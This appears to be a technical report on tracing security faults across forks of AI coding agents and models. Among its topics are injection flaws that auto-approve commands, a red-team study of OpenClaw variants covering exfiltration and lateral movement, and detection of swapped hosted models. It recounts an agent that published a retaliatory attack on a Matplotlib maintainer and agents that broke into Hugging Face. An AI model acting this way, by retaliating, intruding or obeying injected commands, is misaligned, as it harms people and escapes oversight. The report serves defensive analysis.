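
### One identifier and one named product

A CVE record could warn a fork's users if it listed the fork, but version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules for CNAs, from August 2026, still makes this optional. Like version 4.0, it requires a single identifier for products that share vulnerable code (rule 4.2.13) but only requires the record to name at least one product (rule 5.1.3).

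So a CNA that has confirmed a flaw in both Marlpit, a hypothetical framework, and its fork Dunnock can list only Marlpit and still follow both rules. Another rule recommends identifying the vulnerable products, but only "to the degree necessary to uniquely identify the Vulnerability", and naming Marlpit may be enough for that.

A shared identifier lets Marlpit's maintainers recognise the flaw if Dunnock's maintainers find that the original fix is incomplete. It also means that anyone counting vulnerabilities counts this one only once. Separate identifiers would be impractical on a large scale, since Lefeuvre and colleagues' search produced more than 53 million pairs of forks and flaws before filtering.

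But Dunnock's users need information that Marlpit's users don't. They search for the name "Dunnock", and they need to know which Dunnock release contains the fix. That release may come months after Marlpit's, or never. Dunnock may also have different default settings, which can make a minor flaw in Marlpit serious in Dunnock, or the other way round. A separate notice can cover all of this.

Projects can share an identifier and still publish separate notices. Marlpit's record can list Dunnock with its own range of versions, and each project's notice can cite the shared identifier. The rules already recommend something similar for software libraries. When a product updates a library to remove a known flaw, the product's advisory should cite the library's CVE identifier.

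The rules also allow a CNA to list a fork that nobody has checked yet, with the status "unknown". This status may stay permanently if the CNA suspects a problem but has not investigated. Dunnock could therefore appear in the record from the first day without anyone claiming that it is vulnerable, as long as somebody knows that it exists. The rules encourage CNAs to notify a vulnerable product's supplier, but they don't tell CNAs to search for forks.

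### Cline, Roo Code and Kilo Code

Roo Code began as a fork of Cline, and Kilo Code began as a fork of Roo Code. All three are coding agents that work inside a code editor and can run commands on the programmer's computer. In Roo Code, users can let the agent run certain kinds of commands without asking each time. If the software misreads a command, it may approve a dangerous one.

Two records from March 2026 appear to describe one such flaw in related products. MITRE's *CVE-2026-30307* (2026) concerns Roo Code, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-30314* (2026), published a day later, concerns a less well-known agent called Ridvay Code. The descriptions are identical except for the product's name. Both also mention a third product, Syntx, halfway through, possibly because someone wrote the text about Syntx and missed that mention when replacing the name.

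The matching text suggests a common flaw, but neither record shows that Roo Code and Ridvay Code share the faulty code. The separate identifiers don't rule out shared code, because the rules advise a CNA to assign two identifiers when it is unsure.

A scanner that matches product names would miss both records, because their vendor, product and version fields all contain "n/a". The rules allow a CNA to name the product in the description alone. CISA added severity scores and flaw types to both records, but classified one flaw as code injection and the other as operating-system command injection. Ridvay Code has another identifier, listed in releasealert.dev's *CVE-2026-30311*, that looks like a duplicate because it has the same description.

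Similar products can also have different flaws in the same feature. MITRE's *CVE-2026-30302* (2026) covers CodeRider-Kilo, and releasealert.dev's *CVE-2026-30313* covers DSAI-Cline. Both agents could automatically approve dangerous commands, but for different reasons, so a fix for one might not work for the other. Separate identifiers therefore make sense, even though the names suggest that the products are related.

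Roo Code's later vulnerability records create a harder problem for its forks. In 2025 its maintainers fixed two flaws in how it read commands, one in version 3.25.5 (INCIBE's *CVE-2025-57771*, 2025) and the other in version 3.26.0 (OSV's *CVE-2025-58370*). VulnCheck's *Roo Code 3.54.0 Command Injection via Parameter Expansion Parsing* (2026), published on 20 July, describes another flaw, which affects all versions up to 3.54.0. The record is tagged "unsupported-when-assigned", which means that Roo Code no longer receives fixes. On 8 September, after the new CNA rules took effect, VulnCheck published another record for the same versions, reproduced in OffSeq's *CVE-2026-82536* (2026). Both VulnCheck records list only Roo Code.

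A fork with this code may have no upstream fix to copy. Lefeuvre and colleagues' search for unpatched forks would not find such a fork, because the search uses only flaws with a known fix. The fork's maintainers would have to notice a warning about an abandoned project, check whether they still use its code, and write a fix themselves.

Kilo Code's records show how a product's ancestry can change between versions. CIRCL's *GHSA-C934-4H55-JP45* (2025) describes a flaw in Kilo Code up to version 4.86.0 and lists no other product, although the affected file is called ClineProvider.ts. The name suggests that the file came from Cline, but Kilo Code's developers may have added the faulty lines later. Finding out would require comparing the file in all three projects.

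GCVE's *Kilo-Org kilocode Environment Variable config.ts load information disclosure* describes a flaw in Kilo Code versions up to 7.0.47, in a file under the packages/opencode folder. The folder name suggests that Kilo Code had by then taken in code from OpenCode, so an investigator may need to check Cline when dealing with an older version of Kilo Code and OpenCode when dealing with a newer one. According to the record, Kilo Code's vendor did not respond to an early warning about the flaw.

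OSV's record *CVE-2026-8765*, which covers another flaw in Kilo Code, lists a last affected commit (version 7.0.47) but no fix. OSV treats later commits as unaffected, but 7.0.47 may have been the newest version anyone had checked. If so, a fork of the next release would inherit the flaw and still appear safe.

Related agents can also be vulnerable because they use the same editor features. BeyondMachines' *Researchers report a vulnerability class in AI-powered development tools dubbed IDEsaster* describes more than 30 flaws that the security researcher Ari Marzouk found in over ten products, including Cline, Roo Code, Cursor and Windsurf. The flaws received 24 CVE identifiers. Rule 4.2.14 requires separate identifiers when products use another product's functions insecurely but could use them safely. Separate identifiers make sense here because each vendor has to repair its own agent.

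### Outdated browser code in Cursor and Windsurf

Cursor and Windsurf, two code editors with built-in AI agents, are forks of Microsoft's VS Code. VS Code runs on Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications that contains Chromium, the open-source browser Google Chrome is based on. A security fix in Chromium therefore has to reach Electron and then a new release of the fork.

OX Security's *The Curse of the Fork* reported that Cursor and Windsurf were six major Chromium releases behind, while VS Code was up to date. The company then tested one known flaw, CVE-2025-7656, which Google had fixed in Chromium 138 in July 2025. *Forked and Forgotten* reported that the test worked on old versions of VS Code and on the latest versions of Cursor and Windsurf, but failed on current VS Code. This is good evidence that the forks had missed a fix VS Code already had.

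OX's claim that the two editors have 94 vulnerabilities is less certain. OX counted the CVE records published since Cursor last updated Chromium, in March 2025, and tested only one of the flaws. Like the figure of 1.7 million forks, 94 is the number of cases to check.

OX contacted both companies on 12 October 2025. Windsurf had not replied when OX published its findings. Cursor replied that "self-DOS", meaning users crashing their own program, was out of scope. OX objected that the crash came from a memory fault that an attacker could use to run code, though OX had demonstrated only the crash.

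Cursor's security team gave a fuller answer in a thread on the company's forum titled *Fix your know 94 vulnerabilities you selfish devs*. The team accepted that Cursor had inherited known Chromium flaws and said it expected to ship fixes by the end of October. It also argued that the practical risk was limited, because an attack would require the user to follow a link and Cursor asks for approval before risky actions. A user replied that many people who use Cursor are not professional programmers and may not recognise the danger. Another said their employer had banned Cursor because of its response.

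Cursor's 20 October build still contained Chromium 132, about three months after the fix in Chromium 138. Komodo Research's *Patch the Browser you Code in* (2025) found no browser upgrade in the published changes for Cursor 2.0, released on 29 October, while Windsurf's October notes listed a newer browser version. Someone in the forum thread later found Chromium 138 in the latest version of Cursor. The poster welcomed the update but still wanted an official response.

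The flaw already had a CVE identifier from Chromium, so Cursor's delay did not call for a new one. Users had to find out which version of Chromium their copy of Cursor contained to know whether they were affected. Cursor shows this in its About window, which is enough for one person, but checking every copy that way is slow for a company with thousands of installations. One participant in the thread asked Cursor to provide an SBOM so that business customers could trace its components.

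## One agent framework, several models

Two people can install the same release of OpenClaw and connect it to different models. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original Clawdbot ran on Claude, but that OpenClaw has supported models from several producers since its last name change in January 2026. The paper also classifies more than 50 derivatives of OpenClaw. Each combination of product and model may respond differently to the same malicious request, and a record that gives only a framework and its version doesn't capture these differences.

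### The same requests to six products

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, ran 205 test cases on OpenClaw and five products based on it: AutoClaw (Zhipu AI), QClaw (Tencent), KimiClaw (Moonshot AI), MaxClaw (MiniMax) and ArkClaw (Volcano Engine). The cases fall into 13 categories that follow the stages of a break-in, from surveying a network to stealing data and destroying files. One case tells the agent to search the user's command history for the word "password".

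QClaw carried out the most attacks (113 of 205) and MaxClaw the fewest (33). This ranking is hard to interpret because the products ran on different models. Wang and colleagues name no model for MaxClaw or ArkClaw. They pair QClaw with Claude Sonnet 4 in one passage, but elsewhere they say it integrates Kimi 2.5 and lets users switch to other models with one click.

Two comparisons are more informative because each keeps either the framework or the model constant. Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and again with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which is also the model in KimiClaw. The table gives the number of successful attacks.

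| Category | OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini | OpenClaw, Kimi K2.5 | KimiClaw, Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Credential access | 0 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Discovery | 16 of 29 | 14 of 29 | 20 of 29 |
| Resource development | 0 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Execution | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Lateral movement | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
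| All 13 categories | 40 of 205 | 50 of 205 | 84 of 205 |

In OpenClaw, exfiltration (sending stolen data out of the network) succeeded in 0 of 15 attempts with GPT-5.4 mini and 3 of 15 (20%) with Kimi K2.5. If the two models were equally likely to comply, all three successes would fall to the same model about 22% of the time. Zero successes in 15 attempts is also compatible with a true rate of about 20%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which is the rate observed for Kimi K2.5. The overall totals, 40 and 50, are close too, and GPT-5.4 mini complied slightly more often in the discovery category. The results suggest that the model matters, but they are weak evidence for any particular difference.

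The second comparison is stronger. With Kimi K2.5 in both products, lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others on the same network) succeeded in one of 12 cases in OpenClaw (8.33%) and eight of 12 in KimiClaw (66.67%). Chance would produce a split this uneven about 1% of the time. However, this is the largest gap among 13 categories, and chance could produce a gap this unlikely in at least one of them as often as 12% of the time. The difference between the totals, 50 and 84, is much harder to explain by chance, even allowing for the tendency of similar requests to succeed or fail together.

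Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the framework layer, including KimiClaw's tools and more permissive runtime. That is plausible, but KimiClaw passes the user's messages through a plugin to OpenClaw's own gateway, so it isn't a separate framework, and an inventory of either product would include OpenClaw. The cause could be the plugin, the standing instructions, the permissions or the programs installed on the test machine. It could also be a different release of OpenClaw, since the paper gives no version numbers.

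KimiClaw also has a keyword filter on its web page. If a message contains a sensitive path such as /etc/passwd, the page shows that sending failed, and OpenClaw never receives the message. This filter, rather than the model or the framework, may explain why KimiClaw had no successful exfiltrations while OpenClaw had three with the same model.

Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs, although a model's output varies and a refused request might succeed on the second attempt. They also didn't test the fourth combination, KimiClaw with GPT-5.4 mini, so nobody can tell whether changing the model has the same effect in both products. The study does show that two products with the same model and framework can behave very differently.

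### Which copies a warning should cover

An investigator might confirm that OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 sends private files to strangers when an email tells it to. A warning about "OpenClaw" would alarm people whose model refuses such requests. It would also fail to reach people who use Kimi K2.5 in another framework, the same gap as with Larch 4 in the Leeds example. For a behavioural fault like this, the record needs the model, product and settings as well as the framework version.

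It should also list the tested combinations and their results. An entry such as "Three successes in 15 attempts with Kimi K2.5, none in 15 with GPT-5.4 mini, other models untested" is more useful than "affected" or "not affected" because it shows how little evidence there is that the second combination is safe. CVE records could use their "unknown" status for untested combinations if they had a place to list models.

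By contrast, the token theft in CVE-2026-25253 exploited a coding flaw in the framework and didn't depend on the model's decisions. Changing the model would not have helped, so the framework version was the right way to define the affected group.

Some faults involve both the framework and the model. In two of Wang and colleagues' cases, an attacker could get OpenClaw to read files outside its permitted folder, using either a path that led out of the folder or a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. OpenClaw did not properly check where the path ended. A cautious model might refuse the request, but the flaw exists whichever model the user chooses. A record should therefore mark every model choice as affected and note separately that some models make the attack harder. Wang and colleagues recommend working out the file's real location before opening it, which protects OpenClaw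 with any model.

### Composer 2 and its unnamed base model

A warning about a model is useful only to people who know they use it. Cursor, the code editor that had inherited old Chromium flaws, offers models from several companies as well as its own, called Composer. It launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) credited the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means training an already trained model on more data, but the announcement didn't name the model Cursor had started from.

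VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer known as Fynn found this out within hours. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a local program that displayed each request and saw that the model's identifier ended in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". In that identifier, "kimi-k2p5" stands for Kimi K2.5, "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, and "0317" is probably a date two days before the launch. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, and it quickly blocked it again. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees with the discovery.

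Both companies confirmed the base model. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, did so within hours. On 20 March Moonshot posted from its Kimi account that it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation", in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot added that Cursor used the model through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base for the next model.

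Cursor then explained in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that it had compared possible base models on coding knowledge and other measures, chosen Kimi K2.5, trained it further on mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Rush also names Kimi K2.5 in *A technical report on Composer 2*, a post on Cursor's website. The launch announcement mentioned the technical report by 6 April, but the copy from that date still didn't name Kimi K2.5. Sanger's promise held for Composer 2.5, and Chowdhry (2026) named its base model when reporting on it in *Cursor* on 19 May.

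Customers learned which base model Composer 2 used about a day after launch, and only because someone had left an identifying label in the traffic. If Moonshot had published a warning about Kimi K2.5 during that day, people using Composer 2 would have had no reason to read it.

Composer 2 does not necessarily have the same weaknesses as its base model. Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. For Composer 2.5, additional training made up 85% of the total, according to Cursor's *Composer* page. That much training can remove an unsafe tendency, leave it in place or introduce a new one. Wang and colleagues' results for Kimi K2.5 are a reason to test Composer 2, much as a shared commit is a reason to check a fork for an old flaw.

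Even an exact product name does not identify one set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Cursor describes a method that trains its Composer model on real users' interactions and releases an improved version several times a day. Two people who report a problem with "Composer" on the same afternoon may have used different versions of the model.

Cursor also changed its name to Grok Build on 30 November 2026, after SpaceX bought the company, but kept its *agent harness* (another term for an agent framework), according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (AlternativeTo, 2026) adds that the harness now also runs SpaceX's separate terminal tool, which supports models from Anthropic and Google and several with downloadable weights. A December incident report that gives only the name "Grok Build" could refer to either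 program and to any of these models.

### Dated versions, hashes and declared ancestors

The simplest way to record a hosted model is by its dated version name. OpenAI, for example, has offered GPT-4o under that general name, which could refer to newer versions over time, and under dated names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which each refer to a single version. An operator who uses a dated name and logs it with every request can later say which model the agent requested. But the operator receives only text, so they must trust the provider, and any reseller in between, to supply the advertised model.

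For a model with downloadable weights, the operator can hash the files and compare the hashes with the publisher's. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, displays a SHA-256 hash for each large file.

As with code, this check fails if the files change at all. Many operators *quantise* a model, storing its numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory. This changes the hashes, though the operator may reasonably still call it the same model. Comparing files one by one is also less helpful than for code, because a model typically consists of a few very large files and further training usually alters all of them. An *adapter* is a small additional file that changes a model's behaviour without changing the original weights. The hashes of those weights still match, so the operator has to record the adapter's hash as well. Customers cannot hash a model that runs on somebody else's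 servers.

Hugging Face also lets publishers name a model's ancestor in the base_model field of its description and state whether the new model is a fine-tuned version, an adapter, a quantised copy or a merger of several models. The site uses these entries to link each model to its declared derivatives, so an investigator can start with a faulty model and find the models derived from it. A Git repository's own history does not allow this kind of search.

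But a publisher can leave the field out or fill it in wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. The field records the ancestor's page, not an exact version, and covers only models with a page on the site. Composer 2.5 is available only through Cursor, so a search of Kimi K2.5's derivatives on Hugging Face would not find it.

### Testing a hosted model by its answers

Some resellers have a financial reason to substitute a cheaper model for the one a customer pays for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", which resell access to restricted models without documenting where they send customers' requests. The paper tested 24 endpoints, the addresses to which a customer's software sends requests. It counted a reseller's claim about which model it provides as deceptive only if the endpoint's answers matched another specific model, so unusual answers alone were not enough.

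Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, developed a cheap test for identifying models by their answers to simple questions. When asked to pick a random number, letter or colour, a model tends to give some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The test puts five such questions to the suspect endpoint, using 250 requests in total, and compares the answers with those from an endpoint the tester trusts. It combines the five comparisons so that a large difference on one question can count even if the others look normal.

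Miao and colleagues tried the test on 16 models, which gives 240 possible substitutions of one for another, and reported high detection rates. They estimated the cost for four of the models at less than five US cents per test. They set the nominal false-alarm rate at 5%, which is acceptable for one test, but an operator who checked an honest endpoint every week would get two or three false alarms a year.

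The test can also raise an alarm when the model is the same but the provider has changed its settings, such as by adding instructions or altering the temperature. The test cannot distinguish this from a swapped model. An incident investigator may want to know about either change, but the two need different repairs. A dishonest reseller could also evade the test by recognising the five questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

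*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to tolerate honest differences in settings and to catch a provider that swaps the model for only some requests. The tester needs the claimed model's weights and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the claimed model locally and calculate how improbable each reply from the endpoint is. The score is z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ², summed over the reply's tokens (words or parts of words). Here s is the token's *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of its probability, while H and σ² are the mean and variance of surprisal under the model's own predictions.
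2. Choose the one temperature that brings the total of all the replies' scores closest to zero. This absorbs changes that affect the whole batch, such as a provider's choice of temperature.
3. Count the replies that still score above 3. Flag the endpoint if there are more of them than honest use of the model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 common configurations.

The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. This excludes ten others that heavily compressed the weights, inserted their own instructions or ignored the requested temperature. The researchers simulated dishonest providers by mixing another model's replies into those of the claimed model. When 10% of 200 requests were swapped, they detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

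The exceptions all involved an older release of the same model. The table gives detection rates when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B and another model answered 10% of 200 requests.

| Substitute | Short replies, fixed settings | Longer replies, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative of different design | 73% | 100% |
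| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

The zero detection rate matters for tracing faults because a provider that quietly returns to the previous release may also bring back a problem the new release had fixed. Doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help in that setting. Even when the older model answered a quarter of 200 requests, the test detected it only 7% of the time. Two earlier methods did worse in a comparison that used short replies and the same range of honest configurations, and neither detected any of the 10% substitutions.

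*API-TAIL* also cannot check models whose weights are secret, such as GPT-5.4 mini, but Miao and colleagues' method can if the tester has access to a trusted endpoint. Neither test was designed to establish whether one model was built from another. Cursor made Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further, so a test could have correctly found that their answers differed, but that finding would not have ruled out Kimi K2.5 as the base.

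Requests sent after an incident test the model running at that point, which may not be the one that caused the harm. API-TAIL can score saved replies, so an operator who kept the agent's full prompts and replies could perhaps apply it to those from the day of the incident, if the claimed model's weights are public. Miao and colleagues' test needs answers to its own five questions, so it would help only if the operator had been running it before the incident.

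## The Matplotlib incident and what incident databases record

Matplotlib is a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted code to the project, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected it. The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on him. The operator eventually came forward, but the public record still doesn't identify the model that wrote the attack, specify the version of the agent's framework or give the operator's name.

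### What people knew, and when

The agent used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to open a *pull request* (a proposal to change a project's code) for a small speed improvement that Shambaugh had written up as an exercise for new contributors. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions, so he closed the request on Tuesday 10 February. By the next day the agent's blog had a post accusing him of gatekeeping. He had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", according to a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*.

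The account, the rejected code and the blog post were all public on the first day, and Shambaugh had already recognised the author as an AI agent. On 12 February Willison (2026) inferred from a suspicious row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile that the agent seemed to run on the OpenClaw framework. Nobody had come forward as the agent's operator. Shambaugh's second post, which the AI Incident Database's *Report 6871* (2026) reproduces, did not settle whether a person had told the agent to write the attack.

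Shambaugh then asked for help with the agent's GitHub activity, and Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the data. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours into that period. That pattern is good evidence that software was doing the work, but a person could have sent it an instruction at any point.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward with an anonymous statement. Shambaugh published parts of it in the last of four posts, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had set up OpenClaw on a virtual machine, told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and mostly left it alone. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had switched between several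 models from several providers, so no single company saw all of the agent's activity.

The statement came with a copy of SOUL.md, which defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to back down if it was right. OpenClaw's default version of the file invites the agent to rewrite it, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

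The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. Between those two denials, the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent.

### What the operator's statement left out

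The statement, as Shambaugh published it, names OpenClaw but gives no release number. The software had been renamed OpenClaw, its third name, less than two weeks before the attack, and someone still running the old clawdbot package could easily have called it OpenClaw. All known versions of that package had the token flaw, CVE-2026-25253. There is no sign that anyone used the flaw against MJ Rathbun, but a release number of 2026.1.29 or later would have ruled out the flaw. The operator could also have been running a fork or an edited copy.

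The missing model name matters more, because if one model was unusually likely to write such a post, people who use it in other frameworks should know. Because the agent switched between several models, even a full list would not identify the one in use that night, and the model identity tests described earlier would need saved prompts and replies.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator went further and deleted the virtual machine and the server. Unless a copy exists elsewhere, this also destroyed the agent's logs, its settings and the edit history of SOUL.md.

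### The same facts in three databases

The AI Incident Database collects incidents mostly from news articles. Its entry on the Matplotlib incident, *Incident 1373*, contains six reports: Shambaugh's four posts, an article in The Register and a retraction notice from Ars Technica. The entry lists "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun" among the deployers. The database also has a page listing incidents that involve the agent MJ Rathbun. In September 2026, that page still described the operator and model as unidentified.

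The entry names eight implicated AI systems in a single list: the agent, its framework, an unnamed language model, the SOUL.md file, a social network for agents called Moltbook, GitHub, Matplotlib and an "Agentic AI system". The list doesn't record what part each item played, which a reader who knows the story can work out but a program can't. The entry also names Moltbook as a developer of the system, although the operator said only that the agent had spent some time there. It lists one unknown model, but the operator described several.

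An editor has linked the entry to Incident 1392, in which the magazine Ars Technica covered the attack in an article containing AI-generated quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and then retracted it. The link records that one event led to another, but it doesn't help anyone find agents with the same software. Neither do the entry's automatic suggestions, which include a 2016 cryptocurrency theft and two 2017 cases of biased text scoring. The database also has *variants*, similar events that share the causes, harms and AI system of a known incident. Variants are closer to what a recall needs, but nobody can tell whether two incidents involved the same system if neither entry gives a version or a model.

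An OECD monitor also draws on news articles and sorts them into incidents and hazards. A typical entry, *Chinese Officials Use ChatGPT for Cross-Border Intimidation and Disinformation Campaigns* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and an explanation of why the event counts as an incident. It lists the AI system as ChatGPT, a name that covers many models. For MJ Rathbun, the classification would depend on whether a public attack on someone's reputation violated that person's rights, since the OECD's other kinds of harm (to health, infrastructure, property, communities or the environment) fit poorly.

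The company Enkrypt AI runs the Agent Incident Registry, which is designed specifically for agents and which the company describes as "CVE for agent incidents". Every record has a permanent number and codes for the agent's autonomy, how the incident began, any safeguard and whether it held, and whether the agent or a human acted. The MJ Rathbun incident would be difficult to code because a curator would have to decide whether the agent acted alone. If it did, which Shambaugh considers 75% likely, the event is a "safety failure", the class for cases in which no adversary supplied the trigger. If the operator ordered the attack, which he considers 20% likely, it is misuse and belongs under "in the wild".

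The table shows where somebody could enter each fact that an investigator would want.

| Fact | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | List of implicated systems | Summary | Description, possibly vendor |
| Fork | Same list, without its upstream | Summary | Description |
| Version | Description | Summary | Description |
| Model | List of implicated systems | Summary | Description, possibly vendor |
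| Operator | Deployer | Summary | Description |
| Former names | Description | Summary | Description |
| Related incidents | Editor's links, variants | Summary | Description; curators merge duplicates |

A summary or description can include any of these facts, but only if somebody thinks to write them down, and a program can't reliably search free text for them. The Agent Incident Registry's form, *Submit an incident*, asks for a source, a description of up to 2,000 characters, a contact address and a name to credit. "OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot, release unknown, several unnamed models" would take up fewer than 100 characters. The registry redirects readers when it renames a record, so other databases can safely cite its record numbers, but these redirects don't cover changes to software names.

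Separate fields for the framework, version and model would help even when the answer is "unknown", because they would prompt an editor to ask while the operator still has the evidence. Each answer should have a date and a source, since "OpenClaw, inferred from emoji, 12 February" and "OpenClaw, stated by the operator" are different grades of evidence.

### Causes, and the records that separate them

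Better database fields would identify MJ Rathbun's parts but wouldn't show which of them caused the attack. To find the causes of incidents, Ezell and colleagues propose a framework that divides causes into three groups and is based on accident investigation in industries such as aviation.

*System factors* are properties of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, including its training data and feedback, training method, system prompt and scaffolding. *Contextual factors* are the task, the tools and the information the agent receives in a particular situation. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures in what the agent does with its inputs. An agent may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose a bad action, or carry out a reasonable choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues stress that this last category describes behaviour and doesn't assume a human-like mind.

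The groups are causally linked, so a single incident usually has causes in each. For MJ Rathbun, the system factors might include a model that would write personal attacks and a SOUL.md that encouraged stubbornness. The context included a closed pull request and a blog where the agent could publish without approval. The cognitive errors were apparently treating a routine policy decision as prejudice and then choosing to retaliate.

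All of this is plausible, and none of it is proved. Three kinds of record could test it.

- *Activity logs* contain everything that went into and came out of each component, including the model's written reasoning. The operator's messages during the 59 hours would show whether anyone ordered the attack.
- *System documentation and access* covers versions, settings and change logs. A dated history of SOUL.md would show whether the operator or the agent wrote "Don't stand down". With the exact model and the original prompts, an investigator could also rerun the situation and see how often an attack results.
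- *Tool information* describes what each tool could do and what the agent did with it. Much of this survived for MJ Rathbun, because the agent acted through GitHub's public site.

The model's written reasoning is the most useful single record because it is relevant to all three groups of causes, but it doesn't always match the process that produced the model's action.

Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, whether Copilot's model had failed to recognise the hidden commands as an attack or had recognised them and followed them anyway. Those two failures might need different repairs.

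Some of MJ Rathbun's logs may still have existed after its virtual machine was gone, because companies that host models keep their own records. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. If the operator used a provider with similar rules, the prompts from 11 February might have been kept until mid-March. But an investigator would have needed to know which provider to ask and have some right to see the records. If a model runs on the operator's own computer, no provider has a copy of its logs.

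### Identifiers for running agents

Shambaugh called for rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, and for platforms to be required to enforce them. One way to identify agents and trace their owners is to keep a register of running agents. An operator would register an agent and receive an identifier and a secret cryptographic key. The agent would sign its messages with the key, and a site such as GitHub would check the signature against the register. After an incident, an investigator could look up the identifier and contact the operator.

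To help trace a fault, each entry in the register would need a dated list of the agent's framework versions, models and instructions, as well as a name and address, because MJ Rathbun could have kept one identifier through every change of model and every rewrite of SOUL.md. An operator who wants to keep the instructions private could list a hash of them instead.

A signature proves that the sender holds the key, but not that the register entry is true. Shambaugh used a simple version of the same check in his third post on The Shamblog, where he asked anyone claiming to own the agent to send him a unique key and then post it on one of the agent's accounts. Anyone who did this would have shown that they controlled the account, but they could still have lied about the instructions they gave the agent.

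Nothing technical prevents an operator from leaving out the identifier. The agent can use an ordinary account, as MJ Rathbun did. A platform could refuse unidentified agents, but it would first have to distinguish them from people, and the public argued for days about whether a person had written this attack. An operator could also copy one key to a hundred agents or name the wrong model.

Other parties can check some of these claims. A provider that hosts a model knows which account sent each request and which model answered, so it could confirm that part of the entry. A secure chip can sign a hash of the software loaded on a machine, which could show that the machine loaded an unaltered copy of a particular OpenClaw release. Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* includes hardware identity and protected keys among the layers an agent needs. The chip could not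 show which model replied from somebody else's server, and it would help only if the operator used the hardware and let others check the result.

So identifiers would do little against a determined harasser. They are better suited to operators who don't want to hide and would like to know about faults in their software. Those operators are also the most likely to act on a recall notice.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

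On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. The agent had spent several days mapping the company's network and had taken internal credentials. According to *The Courtesy Regime*, by harmoniousdiscourse, Hugging Face could tell that some kind of agent framework was involved but did not know which model was behind it.

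OpenAI provided the answer five days later. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, and had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal evaluation. The victim had enough evidence to detect and stop the attack, but the names of the models were in the developer's records.

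Investigators could then study the case. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons for building safer systems but were too narrow to settle some important questions. In the Matplotlib case, by contrast, nobody could confirm what a single agent's instructions had been.

The difference comes from who held the information and has little to do with how advanced the agents were. OpenAI had built the models and run the evaluation, so it could connect the model, the instructions and the actions. MJ Rathbun's operator had spread the same information over several providers and a rented server, and then deleted the server. Information about most OpenClaw deployments is probably scattered in a similar way, because the framework comes from one place, the model from another, and the settings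 from whoever installed it.

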